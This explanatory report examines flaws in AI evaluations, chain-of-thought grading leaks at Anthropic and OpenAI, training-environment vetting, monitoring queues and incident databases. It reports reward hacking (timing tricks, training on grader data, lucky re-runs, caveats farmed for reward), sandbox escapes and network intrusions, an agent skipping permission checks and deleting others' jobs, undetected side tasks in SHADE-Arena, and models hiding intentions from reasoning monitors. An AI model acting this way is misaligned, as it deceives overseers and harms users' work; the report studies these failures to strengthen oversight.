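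Despite the error, the result is still quite useful for judging whether these models are better hackers than their predecessor, provided that GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage and failed anyway. It is a weaker measure of how hard it is to break into such a network from outside. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing, and both figures might have been higher without the advantage. The error probably doesn't account for the whole result, because the models still had to find attack routes that nobody had deliberately put there.

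The institute also had to decide how to count an interrupted run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated infrastructure problem halted its twelfth run. Counting that run as a failure would give a success rate of 92%. The institute instead reported success in every completed run, which is better as long as readers also learn that one run is missing.

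This error made the models look more dangerous than the evidence strictly supports. In a safety decision, overstating danger is usually less harmful than understating it, but it can still waste effort or lead people to discount the next warning. Because the institute disclosed the error, readers can adjust for it.

### Wrong answer keys and broken graders

An evaluation can run as planned and still produce a wrong score if someone made a mistake when writing the answer key or grading program.

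Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions released in 2025, is an example of a test with a faulty answer key. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI systems for science, checked the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam Chemistry/Biology Answers Are Likely Wrong* (2025) estimates that published research contradicts 29% of the official answers. The exam's creators partly confirmed the problem. If 29% of a key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 71%. A developer that used such a test to measure dangerous biology knowledge would underestimate its best models the most.

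Programming tests usually score answers with a program instead of an answer key. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software, and a model solves a problem if its fix passes a set of automatic tests. OpenAI helped create the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers screen the problems. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes the company's audit of 138 problems that models often failed, which found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. Many of the tests rejected correct fixes, for instance because they required a detail that the description didn't mention.

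That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The 59.4% rate can't be extended to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI had picked the ones most likely to be flawed. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory, so the benchmark could understate one model's ability and overstate another's, depending on what each had seen in training. All of the flawed problems had passed human screening, which fits the evidence that people inspecting spreadsheets miss many errors.

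Graders can also be too lenient. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found errors in tests for AI agents that could distort measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms. In τ-bench, a test of airline customer service, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. The agent should refuse some of the requests in that test and leave the booking database unchanged, but the grader could not distinguish refusing from doing nothing.

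The paper turns such findings into an Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Two of its main questions are whether only an agent with the ability being tested can solve the task, and whether the grader's result matches real success. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a test of hacking, reduced the overestimate of performance by 33%. Running an agent that does nothing is an especially easy check, because any score well above zero needs an explanation.

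Some graders fail only when a model finds a way to exploit them. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview did this in two new ways. In a task that measured how much it could speed up a training program, the model moved the real work outside the part being timed. In a forecasting task, it found the data the grader would use and trained on it. Anthropic's software checks every transcript for such problems, and people reviewed all runs with the maximum score. The company excluded the affected runs. Reviewing the top scores is sensible, but it left the software alone to catch cheating in runs that scored below the maximum.

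The same system card contains a milder example from everyday use. Asked to make a program faster, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments after it had finished, many of them on identical code, to get a lucky measurement. The typical time was about 7.58 microseconds, and the model recorded 7.473 as its new best. The 1.4% difference comes entirely from chance. Any score defined as the best of many attempts can improve by chance in this way, so a fair comparison must give each model the same number of attempts.

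Anthropic's analysis of the July incidents relied heavily on models as graders, and its researchers could not check every verdict by hand. They advise readers to trust comparisons between conditions more than any single rate. A grader that is too strict by the same amount in every condition will still rank two conditions correctly, but both percentages will be wrong.

### Wrong settings and wrong figures

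Before publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic found that a bug had limited some evaluations to 200,000 tokens of context, the amount of text a model can consider at once. The limit applied by default even to models that can handle a million tokens. Like the weaker scaffold in the example of the 40 practice tasks, it would not have produced an error message.

This is a software fault, but the person who set up each run also failed to notice that the model was working with a fifth of its capacity. Anthropic reran the tests for Claude Opus 4.6, published the updated scores and concluded that its earlier decisions still stood. The card doesn't show the old scores beside the new ones, so readers have to check the previous card to find the size of the correction. Without the correction, the error could have exaggerated the newer model's improvement, because the older model was tested under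 a handicap.

Reports about errors have also contained copying errors. In July, Anthropic wrote that the malicious software had been available for roughly an hour. The September assessment first gave about 90 minutes, which Anthropic corrected a day later to less than an hour. In the same update, Anthropic corrected a statement that the research model had broken into several neighbouring systems, when it had tried several and entered one.

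According to a caption in the same assessment, Mythos 5 was the model most likely to try to leave its enclosure, but the chart shows a higher rate for the older Sonnet 4.6 (70%) than for Mythos 5 (59%). This doesn't affect the main finding that the newest models did better (15% for Opus 5 and 0% for Mythos 5.1), though someone who read only the caption would be wrong about which model ranked highest.

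Corrections of this kind are mostly small. The revised benchmark scores for Opus 4.6 moved by 0.24 and 0.1 percentage points. Outsiders and rival developers have found far larger flaws in the benchmarks themselves, such as errors in 29% of an answer key and 38% credit for doing nothing. A miscopied figure is easier to fix because the correct one exists somewhere, and anyone who compares the two records will see the difference. When the answer key is wrong, comparing records won't reveal the error, and finding it takes someone who can work out the answer independently.

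## Errors in checking training environments

A faulty grader in training changes the model, whereas one in an evaluation produces a wrong score that someone can correct later. Each reinforcement learning environment pairs a task with a grader, a program that scores the model's attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. If a model can earn the reward for fixing a bug by deleting the test that detects the bug, it learns to delete tests, a behavior researchers call reward hacking.

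Developers check environments for such flaws and control what the scoring program can read. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that some of their scoring programs had read the model's chain of thought, which both companies try to keep out of grading. At Anthropic, some flawed tasks also stayed in training longer than they should have because reviewers had wrongly dismissed flags raised about them.

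### Why graders should not see the reasoning

A model's reasoning can reveal cheating that isn't visible in its final answer. In one experiment, OpenAI gave a monitor access to the reasoning, actions and output of an agent that had to make software tests pass. The monitor was very good at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. This mattered because the agent found two tricks during training that affected nearly all of its environments.

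Penalising a model whenever its reasoning reveals a plan to cheat can teach it to cheat without writing about it. Suppose a model writes that it can't fix a bug and will skip the test, and a grader that reads this gives it a low reward. Next time, the model can avoid the penalty by fixing the bug or by skipping the test without mentioning it, and the second is often easier. After enough episodes, the model may still cheat while its reasoning shows no sign of it, and anyone who cites that reasoning as evidence of safety will be misled.

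Training can penalise harmful reasoning even if nobody writes a rule against it. A grader meant to judge only the quality of an answer may still mark it down if the accompanying reasoning mentions deceiving the user. The effect can also pass to later models, because developers train them partly on transcripts from earlier ones. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was trained on transcripts from earlier models, which were themselves trained on transcripts from still earlier ones, going back to some that had an incentive to minimise harmful content in their reasoning.

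The chain of thought is an incomplete record even without such pressure. In the same document, its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic wrote that it had little confidence in any leading model to give a complete and accurate picture of its reasoning. It made the narrower claim that a model will probably do much worse on a task that takes many steps of thought, each building on the last, if it doesn't write the steps down. Reading the chain of thought therefore offers some protection against elaborate secret plans, but little against simple misconduct such as doing a job slightly badly on purpose. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, thinks that training on the chain of thought mostly changes what a model chooses to write when it doesn't need to write anything. If so, such training mainly makes simple misconduct harder to detect.

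### Three disclosures from Anthropic

The first exposure, in Claude Opus 4 (released in 2025), involved no known software fault. Anthropic (2025) disclosed in a pilot risk report that training had applied some pressure that probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning. The company had no strict policy against this, and internal miscommunications about it became clear only when METR, which was reviewing the report, asked about the subject. Anthropic had moved away from the practice in its newer models, partly because of METR's questions.

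In December, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued to refrain from training on the chain of thought. Two months later, however, it reported in the card for Opus 4.6 that a technical error had let the reasoning affect the reward in fewer than one in 10,000 episodes. All of these episodes involved a simulated user asking for a long report on a topic related to misuse, and they were concentrated towards the end of training. The error was rare, but it affected the kind of request for which a safety reviewer would most want to know the model's reasoning.

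The third disclosure, in April 2026, concerned the much larger error that exposed the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's episodes. The affected episodes came from operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases, the error also exposed the reasoning to preference models, which score answers by predicting what people would prefer. Anthropic added that the same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It had therefore missed this error in Opus 4.6 when it published that model's card, although it had found the small one.

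Anthropic revised these figures in its August 2026 risk report. thezvi quotes the new estimates, which are lower bounds: 0.2% of episodes for Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8, and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Opus 4.6 figure is at least 20 times the share first reported. The Mythos Preview figure is lower than in April, perhaps because the new estimates count only exposed episodes that Anthropic went on to train on, though that is a guess. Anthropic admitted that it had found more leaks after believing it had removed almost all of them.

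According to Webull, a brokerage that publishes market news, new controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%. That would be a large improvement on 2.7%, but a share just under the target could still be ten times what Anthropic first reported for Opus 4.6.

An exposure of this kind is hard to notice because a model that has learned to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning would look better than before. Most training bugs make a model worse at something, which a test can pick up. For example, Anthropic built a dataset to teach a model to own up to bad behaviour. In each example the model misbehaved and then admitted it, and it was supposed to learn only from the admission. A bug made it learn from the whole example, so an early version of the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also learned to misbehave. According to the August report, as quoted by thezvi, that version was about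 twice as likely to continue a harmful reply that someone else had started as Mythos Preview had been at a similar stage. Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted training from an earlier point.

### Whether the exposure did any harm

The best available evidence comes from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must finish an ordinary job and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, compared with 26% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview succeeded undetected in 3.8% of runs with long reasoning, up from about zero. In April, Anthropic was unsure whether the exposure had contributed. By August, according to thezvi, it believed the exposure had substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview's reasoning, although it saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful.

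The exposure is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the big drop in mentions came with Opus 4.6, whose estimated exposure was very small. In that model's card, Anthropic suggested other causes: training on reasoning text from older models, and the model sometimes thinking aloud in its answers, where graders are supposed to look. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that the second cause matters more than the accidents, in which case fixing every leak would leave much of the problem in place.

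### Redwood's criticism of the process

Redwood Research was more worried about what the repeated error revealed than about Mythos Preview itself. It thought the changes Anthropic made after the small error in Opus 4.6 should at least have stopped this particular mistake from happening again. The larger error went unnoticed through the training of three models.

Redwood argues that a developer that plans to rely on safety evaluations for much more capable models has to know that it trained and tested those models as intended. If it accidentally trains a model on material it meant to keep for testing, the test results will look good because of that training. If it accidentally leaves a small part of a model's activity unmonitored, a capable model may find the gap. Redwood also expects such mistakes to become more common as developers hand more of the work to AI systems, which tend to do well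 on whatever someone is likely to check and may neglect the rest.

Redwood calls its account of how the error arose "wild speculation". It imagines that many groups were building environments in parallel, that any of them could make the same mistake, and that nobody was directly responsible for preventing it. Redwood guesses that noticing the problem in the earlier models would have taken one person a few hours, and that setting up a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments would have taken a couple of person-weeks. It proposes two low-effort checks, auditing 100 random samples and altering the reasoning text to see whether the reward changes. Redwood doesn't know what Anthropic's code looks like, so its time estimates may well be too low.

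Anthropic later traced the leak to several misconfigurations in the software behind its production environments, and found other problems in messy code that had built up over time. This sounds more like neglected shared software than separate teams repeating one mistake, though both could be true. Anthropic has not said whether anyone was responsible for preventing the leak.

The main reply to the criticism is that Anthropic relied little on the chain of thought in arguing that its models were safe. Redwood concedes this and says that preserving the reasoning as evidence was therefore not a top priority for Anthropic. It adds that the incidents should not be taken as typical of Anthropic's safety work, and that the company probably takes more care over the parts its safety case depends on.

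That concession may be too generous. The biological-weapons filters missing from Anthropic's contractor platforms were a central safeguard, and nobody noticed their absence for almost a year either. Still, the exposures did not overturn the conclusion that Mythos Preview was safe enough to use, because that conclusion rested mostly on other evidence. But Anthropic lost a source of evidence it might have wanted later, when a more capable model made the other sources less convincing.

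### The same fault at OpenAI

In the same post, Redwood applauded OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. It did so because the models seemed quite willing to describe their intention to misbehave, and because it had heard that people at OpenAI were putting a lot of effort into the problem.

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same mistake. It had built a system to detect this kind of training automatically, and a scan of past training runs found that some graders, which were AI models that scored transcripts, had been able to see the models' reasoning. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

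OpenAI showed a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, which published its assessment as *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). The review mentions in passing that the share of exposed episodes was 8% for each of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had given that figure only for Mythos Preview.

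OpenAI ran several tests for harm. In the first, it compared scores from the grader that could see the reasoning with scores from one that could not. It also compared versions of the second grader that had slightly different instructions. Seeing the reasoning changed the scores no more than rewording the instructions did.

OpenAI then checked the models using its score for how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning, which stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, though not of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found the score unaffected. Finally, it graded reasoning on purpose in a series of experiments to see how much grading it takes to change what a model writes. All but one of the experiments used more affected samples than any released model had, and they did not produce substantial changes in the features OpenAI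 measured.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI that serious damage was unlikely. It estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too specific for the tests to catch. For instance, two graders might disagree on 3% of episodes because their instructions differ, which would hide a 1% effect caused by seeing the reasoning.

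Redwood illustrates the danger with a hypothetical case in which a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader penalizes it only in those episodes. The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, so the monitoring score would not change. Redwood put the chance that something like this had happened, with the model suppressing signs of dangerous goals, at perhaps 3%.

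The review contains a small arithmetic error of its own. It gives the product of 1.5% and 0.1% as 1.5 in 10,000, when the answer is 1.5 in 100,000, so the pressure in its hypothetical example is ten times weaker than stated. This weakens the example somewhat, but the underlying difficulty remains, because a small share of a very large training run can still be a lot of training. If the run came to ten trillion tokens, which Redwood suggests is possible, the corrected share would be 150 million tokens. OpenAI treats the real size as a trade secret.

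So the reassurance depends partly on trusting OpenAI. Redwood says that readers who suspect the company of reporting selectively should not find the published evidence convincing at all. In OpenAI's favour, it added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing.

The stakes also differ somewhat from those at Anthropic. OpenAI lists chain-of-thought monitoring as one of its layers of defence, alongside safety training, behavioural testing and code review by AI agents. Damage to this monitoring would weaken a safeguard already in use, although others would remain.

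Redwood's praise was reasonable given what it could observe, but a model can still discuss misbehaving openly after some of its reasoning has been graded. OpenAI seems to have learned of the errors only by scanning its records. A developer that hasn't disclosed such an exposure may have avoided the mistake or may not have checked for it.

### More flags than people could judge

Keeping the reasoning away from the grader doesn't help if the task itself rewards cheating. Anthropic did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to cheat until late in training, and has been building tools to find such tasks since that model. The tools grew from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of every environment, before and during each training run.

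People still caught some problems by noticing that a model was behaving oddly. In February 2026, Mythos Preview began addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, including on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It was also adding excessive caveats to its answers to collect a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a version of the model without these habits, and changed the environments responsible.

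When Anthropic tested a key part of its automated training monitor on a set of realistic reward hacks, the monitor detected about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe problem. It was less reliable when a model did only the part of a task that would be graded, or stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. The test covered only hacks that Anthropic already knew about, so the detection rate for new ones could be lower. Anthropic also checked environments before training. It had not measured how well that check worked, but it knew that some bad environments had got through.

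By that spring, the weak point was the queue of flagged environments awaiting human review. The queue keeps growing if more environments arrive each week than reviewers can judge. If software flags 30 a week and reviewers can judge 20, they will be 100 behind after ten weeks. They can catch up only if the company adds reviewers, produces fewer environments or flags fewer of them, or if they spend less time on each one.

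Anthropic has not published how often its reviewers dismissed a correct flag, but such dismissals could matter more than the software's own misses. Suppose 100 of a hypothetical company's 1,000 environments are flawed. The software flags 90 of those, along with 90 of the 900 sound ones. Half of the reviewers' 180 flags are false alarms, so they get used to finding nothing wrong. If they dismiss one correct flag in five, they let 18 flawed environments through, compared with the 10 the software missed. Reducing the false alarms would shorten the queue and give reviewers more reason to take each flag seriously.

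Flawed training environments can teach a model something more serious than one bad habit. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that a model had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. It then tested the trained model in scenarios where another AI model simulated the computer systems. The trained model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on making biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's released models.

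The experiment used a high concentration of flawed environments, so it doesn't show how much harm a few would do among thousands of sound ones. Anthropic suspects that its imperfect vetting contributed to the intrusions it disclosed in July 2026, but it calls this a hypothesis and doesn't think cheating in training was the only cause.

### The April freeze

In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. It rebuilt the software they ran on and required every reward and environment to meet an agreed specification. The specification came with technical measures to make accidental training on the chain of thought less likely. Each environment's owners tested and repaired it during the pause. Anthropic also rebuilt the review process from scratch, and repaired environments had to be recertified before another training run.

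During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and put them back only after fixing them. Because these environments were already in use, the earlier review had either missed the problems or not dealt with them in time. The figure counts environments rather than episodes, however, and a flawed environment does less damage if a model rarely trains in it.

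Some of the faults were in software. The reward code could read text it was not supposed to, and some scoring programs rewarded cheating. A specification works well for this kind of fault because a program can apply it to every environment in the same way, no matter which team built the environment or how busy that team is. OpenAI's automated scan works well for the same reason.

The other faults were in human procedure. Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to avoid putting pressure on Opus 4's reasoning. It produced environments faster than it reviewed them, and its reviewers dismissed correct flags. Software can't decide a company's priorities, and a fixed rule usually can't settle a flag that needs a person's judgement. Misconfigurations fall between software faults and human ones, because the wrong setting is in the software but a person probably chose it or failed to notice it.

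A freeze on new work gives reviewers a chance to catch up, but the backlog will return unless the company then reviews environments faster or builds them more slowly. Anthropic said at the end of August that it was still failing to detect some flawed environments. It was tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, and expected to work more closely with environment owners to make the flags more accurate.

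After the July incidents, it also paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks and added a monitor for escape attempts. Most training had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review. In September, Anthropic repeated a warning that monitoring and preventing reward hacking both get harder as models advance.

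## Incident tracking: how problems are noticed, recorded and passed on

Flagged training environments arrive in one queue, but once a model is working inside a company, the first sign of trouble may be a monitor's flag, a colleague's complaint or an odd result. People must notice the problem, decide how urgent it is (triage), record it so that others can follow the case, find out what happened, fix it and tell anyone else who could learn from it.

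Suppose an AI agent tidying up a computing cluster deletes 300 jobs that belong to other people. A monitor flags the agent's transcript, a researcher complains that a job has vanished, and the cluster's operators notice idle machines. If each of these leads to a separate record, the company appears to have had three incidents. If everyone assumes that someone else has recorded the event, there is no record. If the operators log it as a hardware fault, anyone who later searches for agents' mistakes won't find it.

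### How problems come to light

Anthropic's April 2026 risk update describes how the company notices problems. Software reads records of Claude's work inside the company afterwards and flags suspicious ones. Problems also surface when people or AI models review old code, when researchers check results the model produced, and when security systems raise an alarm. Users outside the company report problems by pressing a thumbs-down button, sending emails or posting on social media.

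Anthropic relies partly on its staff's distrust of the model. Staff have a reason to check the model's work because they know it overclaims research results and makes simple mistakes that can make a safety measure look less promising than it is.

Several problems in the August 2026 risk report were discovered because somebody noticed something odd. One person opened the shared notebook because progress seemed slow, and found that the agents had quietly stopped looking for new techniques. Staff investigating a new model's strange behaviour discovered that unwanted research transcripts were back in the training data. The blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* concludes that purpose-built detection systems were almost never the first to find a problem.

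That conclusion comes from a list of failures, though, and a problem that a monitor catches promptly is less likely to appear on such a list. In April, Anthropic reported that its monitoring had caught several of the most important dangerous actions Mythos Preview took, and several cases of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected.

Slow detection can do more damage than a slow response. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes how contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key that let them use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, so more than 99% of the exposure came before anyone at the company knew.

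### Which cases reach a person

Anthropic's monitors raise more flags than people could read. A second round of software removes common false alarms and summarises the rest. Researchers then review about 50 trajectories (full records of an agent's steps on a task) a week and escalate whatever needs more attention.

The new risk report in August gave the same figure, "on the order of 50 trajectories per week" (quoted by thezvi). On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had extended this monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents, but did not say whether it had added reviewers. If the number stays at 50 as monitoring grows, it will mainly reflect how much reviewers can read rather than how often something goes wrong.

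Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by accident. The first round of software flagged both events, but neither reached a reviewer through the pipeline. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the second round prioritizes actions that could lead to very serious harm, such as sabotaging safety research.

By that standard, the software may have sorted the deletions correctly. The April risk update explicitly excluded "honest mistakes" from the threat it assessed, and these deletions were apparently mistakes. But they also clearly went against what users wanted, and Anthropic said it would like such cases to reach a reviewer. A case can therefore be sorted correctly for the risk assessment and still not reach a reviewer.

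According to thezvi, the August report put severe violations of a user's intent first among what the monitors look for. This doesn't establish that a similar deletion would now be passed on to a person. thezvi would add a category for anything the monitor cannot explain, which would help with events nobody had thought to define but give the same reviewers more cases.

### A queue with too many cases

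Anthropic has not published how many cases its reviewers receive or whether they have a backlog. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 cases arrive each week and reviewers can read 50. The backlog then grows by 20 a week and reaches 200 after ten weeks. If reviewers take cases in order of arrival, a case that arrives then will wait four weeks, by which time an agent could have repeated the same mistake many times.

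Staff could instead raise the score a case needs to reach a reviewer, so that only the 50 highest-scoring cases get through each week. This would remove the backlog, but 200 cases would still go unread over ten weeks.

Which approach finds more of the serious cases depends on how well the scores work. Suppose that 7 of each week's 70 cases are serious, and that 6 of those 7 score high enough to be among the top 50:

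| After ten weeks | Reviewing in order of arrival | Raising the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cases read | 500 | 500 |
| Cases unread | 200, waiting in a queue | 200, filtered out |
| Serious cases read | About 50 | 60 |
| Serious cases unread | About 20, which someone may still read | 10, which nobody is due to read |

Raising the threshold is the better choice in this example, because reviewers read ten additional serious cases with the same effort. But it also makes the workload look manageable, whereas a growing backlog would give managers a reason to hire reviewers or fix the source of the problem. If the scores were no better than chance, about 20 serious cases would fall below the threshold, and the workload would look just as manageable.

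Reading a random sample of the rejected cases would show roughly how many serious ones the threshold excludes. Anthropic did something similar when it checked the models that monitored training and scored behavioural tests. It chose a substantial minority of the transcripts by random sampling, text searches or other methods that did not depend on the models' scores.

Some events need a response before the next weekly review. After the July incidents, Anthropic added blocking monitors to its cyber tests that alert a person immediately. Somebody still has to be available and know what to do, as Knight Capital's 97 unread emails showed.

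### From a Slack message to an investigation

When people at Anthropic discover strange behaviour, they report it on Slack, and staff then decide how much to investigate it. A chat message is quick to write, which probably encourages reporting, but it has no owner or status unless someone assigns them. Two people may describe the same event in different channels, and a discussion can stop without anyone deciding that the case is closed. Anthropic does not say whether staff also enter the reports in a tracking system, so these problems are risks of reporting by chat, not documented failures.

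Anthropic lists other routes for employees: an emergency system for potentially harmful uses of its services, a general forum for safety concerns, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of its safety policy. An accidental deletion doesn't clearly belong in the first or the last. An employee deciding where to report it may pick the wrong place or give up, although the general forum reduces that risk.

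A report without a log behind it can be impossible to resolve. The August risk report describes another mass deletion, which happened after an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started other agents without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. According to ai.rud.is, the missing jobs were the first sign of a problem. This incident is apparently separate from the two mass deletions in April, since the monitors had flagged both of those.

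Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record that could confirm this. The agent's intent affects what needs fixing. If it misidentified its jobs, it may need clearer labels or narrower permissions, but knowingly deleting other people's work would be a more serious problem. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks, which helps in either case.

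Anthropic is more likely to assign many people to a major problem, such as reward hacking, than to investigate failures that are rare and have no clear path to serious harm. That is a sensible use of limited time, but staff need to know how rare a failure is, and they can't count cases that nobody recorded. One accidental deletion looks like bad luck, so nobody will notice a pattern of three unless reports of all three reach the same person or system.

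In its roadmap, Anthropic plans to have comprehensive, centralised records of its critical AI development work by 1 January 2027 and to analyse them with AI, which it calls moving toward an "eyes on everything" state. These records would make it easier to connect cases and reconstruct events, but the analysis would also create more flags for someone to judge. The roadmap contained a small record-keeping error. Its main text gave 15 September as the deadline for a security project, while its list of updates gave the correct date, 30 September. Anthropic fixed the mistake in July 2026.

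### Correcting the problem and closing the case

After an investigation, Anthropic expects staff to undo the damage where they can, look for similar cases, and add a quick safeguard. They may later change how they train models or study the underlying cause. Staff can easily skip the search for similar cases because the original problem already seems solved. Knight Capital, for example, fixed one system after its 2011 error and did not check the others.

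Anthropic acknowledged in April that it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations identify misaligned models or find effective remedies. It expected the investigations to catch blatant misbehaviour, and noted that people do most of this research, partly in face-to-face conversations. Talking in person makes it harder for a model to interfere with an investigation, but the reasons for a decision may then go unrecorded.

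Closing a case too early can leave a wrong explanation on record. Anthropic says its wish to disclose quickly partly explains why its first search for the July incidents was incomplete and why its early account of what the models believed was mistaken. But waiting for a complete analysis would have left the affected organisations uninformed for longer. A preliminary report that staff can reopen is a reasonable compromise, as long as readers of the first version also hear about the corrections.

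### Telling other organisations

Anthropic began the search that uncovered the July incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed incidents of its own. Sharing an incident can therefore help other developers find existing problems as well as prevent new ones.

Publication often takes months. Anthropic closed the gap in its contractor platforms' biological filters in April 2026 and described it publicly in its 14 August risk report. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, so a problem fixed just after one report may not become public until the next. Anthropic also belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group through which developers share information about risks. In 2026, the forum announced plans to extend this sharing beyond its members.

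In September, Anthropic said it was setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what to report and when. Fixed criteria would make it harder to leave out an embarrassing case without breaking a stated rule. For now, developers mostly decide for themselves what to disclose beyond the reports some laws require.

### Public records of AI incidents

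Two public databases collect incidents from many organisations, but they handle the work differently. The AI Incident Database depends heavily on human editors. The other is a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. For example, the summary and classification in its entry on the July incidents, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, are marked as AI-generated.

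| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor, judging by this entry |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | News articles, legal filings and other public documents | News articles |
| Human editing | Editors write or review the title, summary and labels | No sign of human editing in the summary or explanation |
| Automated classification | A tool can fetch a source's text, which editors check | Software chooses between "incident" and "hazard" and explains its choice |
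| Duplicates | Editors search for the event first and attach later articles to the existing record | The entry has a list for articles about the same event |
| Delay | Editors may add a note explaining a long gap | The entry is dated 1 September, a month after Anthropic's first disclosure |

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the editors' rules. An incident is a specific event in which an AI system played a part in alleged harm or near harm. To decide whether AI played a part, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. A danger that has not yet led to an incident is an "issue". Editors do not try to establish whether every allegation is true.

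Distinguishing reports from incidents prevents many duplicates. A news article and a later lawsuit about the same event are two reports that belong under one incident. A count published in 2025 gave more than 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, so counting each report as an incident would have made the total about four times as high.

Deciding what counts as one incident can still be difficult. The misconfigured Irregular tests led to four intrusions by Claude models in seven runs, and to others by competitors' models. Editors could treat these intrusions as one incident or several. Atherton and McGregor allow separate records for a whole campaign and for its parts if both are useful. That helps people find cases, but anyone who adds up the entries could count the same intrusion twice.

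Editors also have to use judgement when recording dates. They use the date of the event if they know it, then the date when harm first occurred, and the publication date only as a last resort. An editor interviewed by the AI Incident Database said that finding the first date of harm and the system's developer can take a lot of time, and that one article may describe several harms. If an editor in a hurry enters the publication date instead, an old problem could look new.

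Automated classification saves some of that work, but the OECD entry contains errors that a knowledgeable editor would probably have caught. It labels the AI systems' task as "event/anomaly detection", although the models were attacking computer networks. Its summary refers to a temporary halt in AI training, but Anthropic had paused only its higher-risk training environments. It also dates the incidents to between April and July 2026, but eight days after the entry's date, Anthropic published details of a fourth intrusion, from January.

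The OECD entry correctly classifies the events as an incident and identifies the misconfiguration, which would be enough for someone skimming the news. The errors matter more to a researcher who counts incidents by type or date. It isn't possible to tell from one entry how often the OECD's software makes such mistakes, or from the AI Incident Database's detailed rules how consistently its editors follow them.

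Both databases also depend on what becomes public. The AI Incident Database describes its records as "public incidents", not all those known within the industry. Its initial collection came partly from the first three pages of Google results for chosen keywords, so it favoured events that had already attracted attention. An accidental deletion inside an AI company would not normally appear in either database unless the company disclosed it.

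The database's definition of near harm excludes some useful cases even when they are public. It counts a case where a worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot just in time, but usually not one where the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. This keeps routine shutdowns out of the database, but a developer might learn a lot from how often its last safeguard is triggered.

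### What aviation does differently

The AI Incident Database compares itself to similar databases in aviation and computer security. The best-known aviation example, the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, gets much of its information from people who saw or made the mistake. NASA has run it for the aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report a problem even if it caused no harm.

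People who report an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty from the regulator, though accidents and crimes are not covered. NASA also removes identifying details before adding a report to the public database. Both protections matter because the person who knows most about a mistake is often the one who could be punished for it. At an AI developer, that person might be the engineer who left a test connected to the internet.

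Standard forms make the reports easier to compare. They record details such as the type of aircraft, the weather and the phase of flight, so an analyst can look for the same mistake at different airlines. A form for AI evaluations could record the model version, the permitted targets, the network settings and how somebody noticed the problem. With such reports from each of Irregular's clients, an analyst could have quickly spotted that the incidents shared a supplier. A form wouldn't have helped before July, however, because Anthropic did not yet know that anything had happened.

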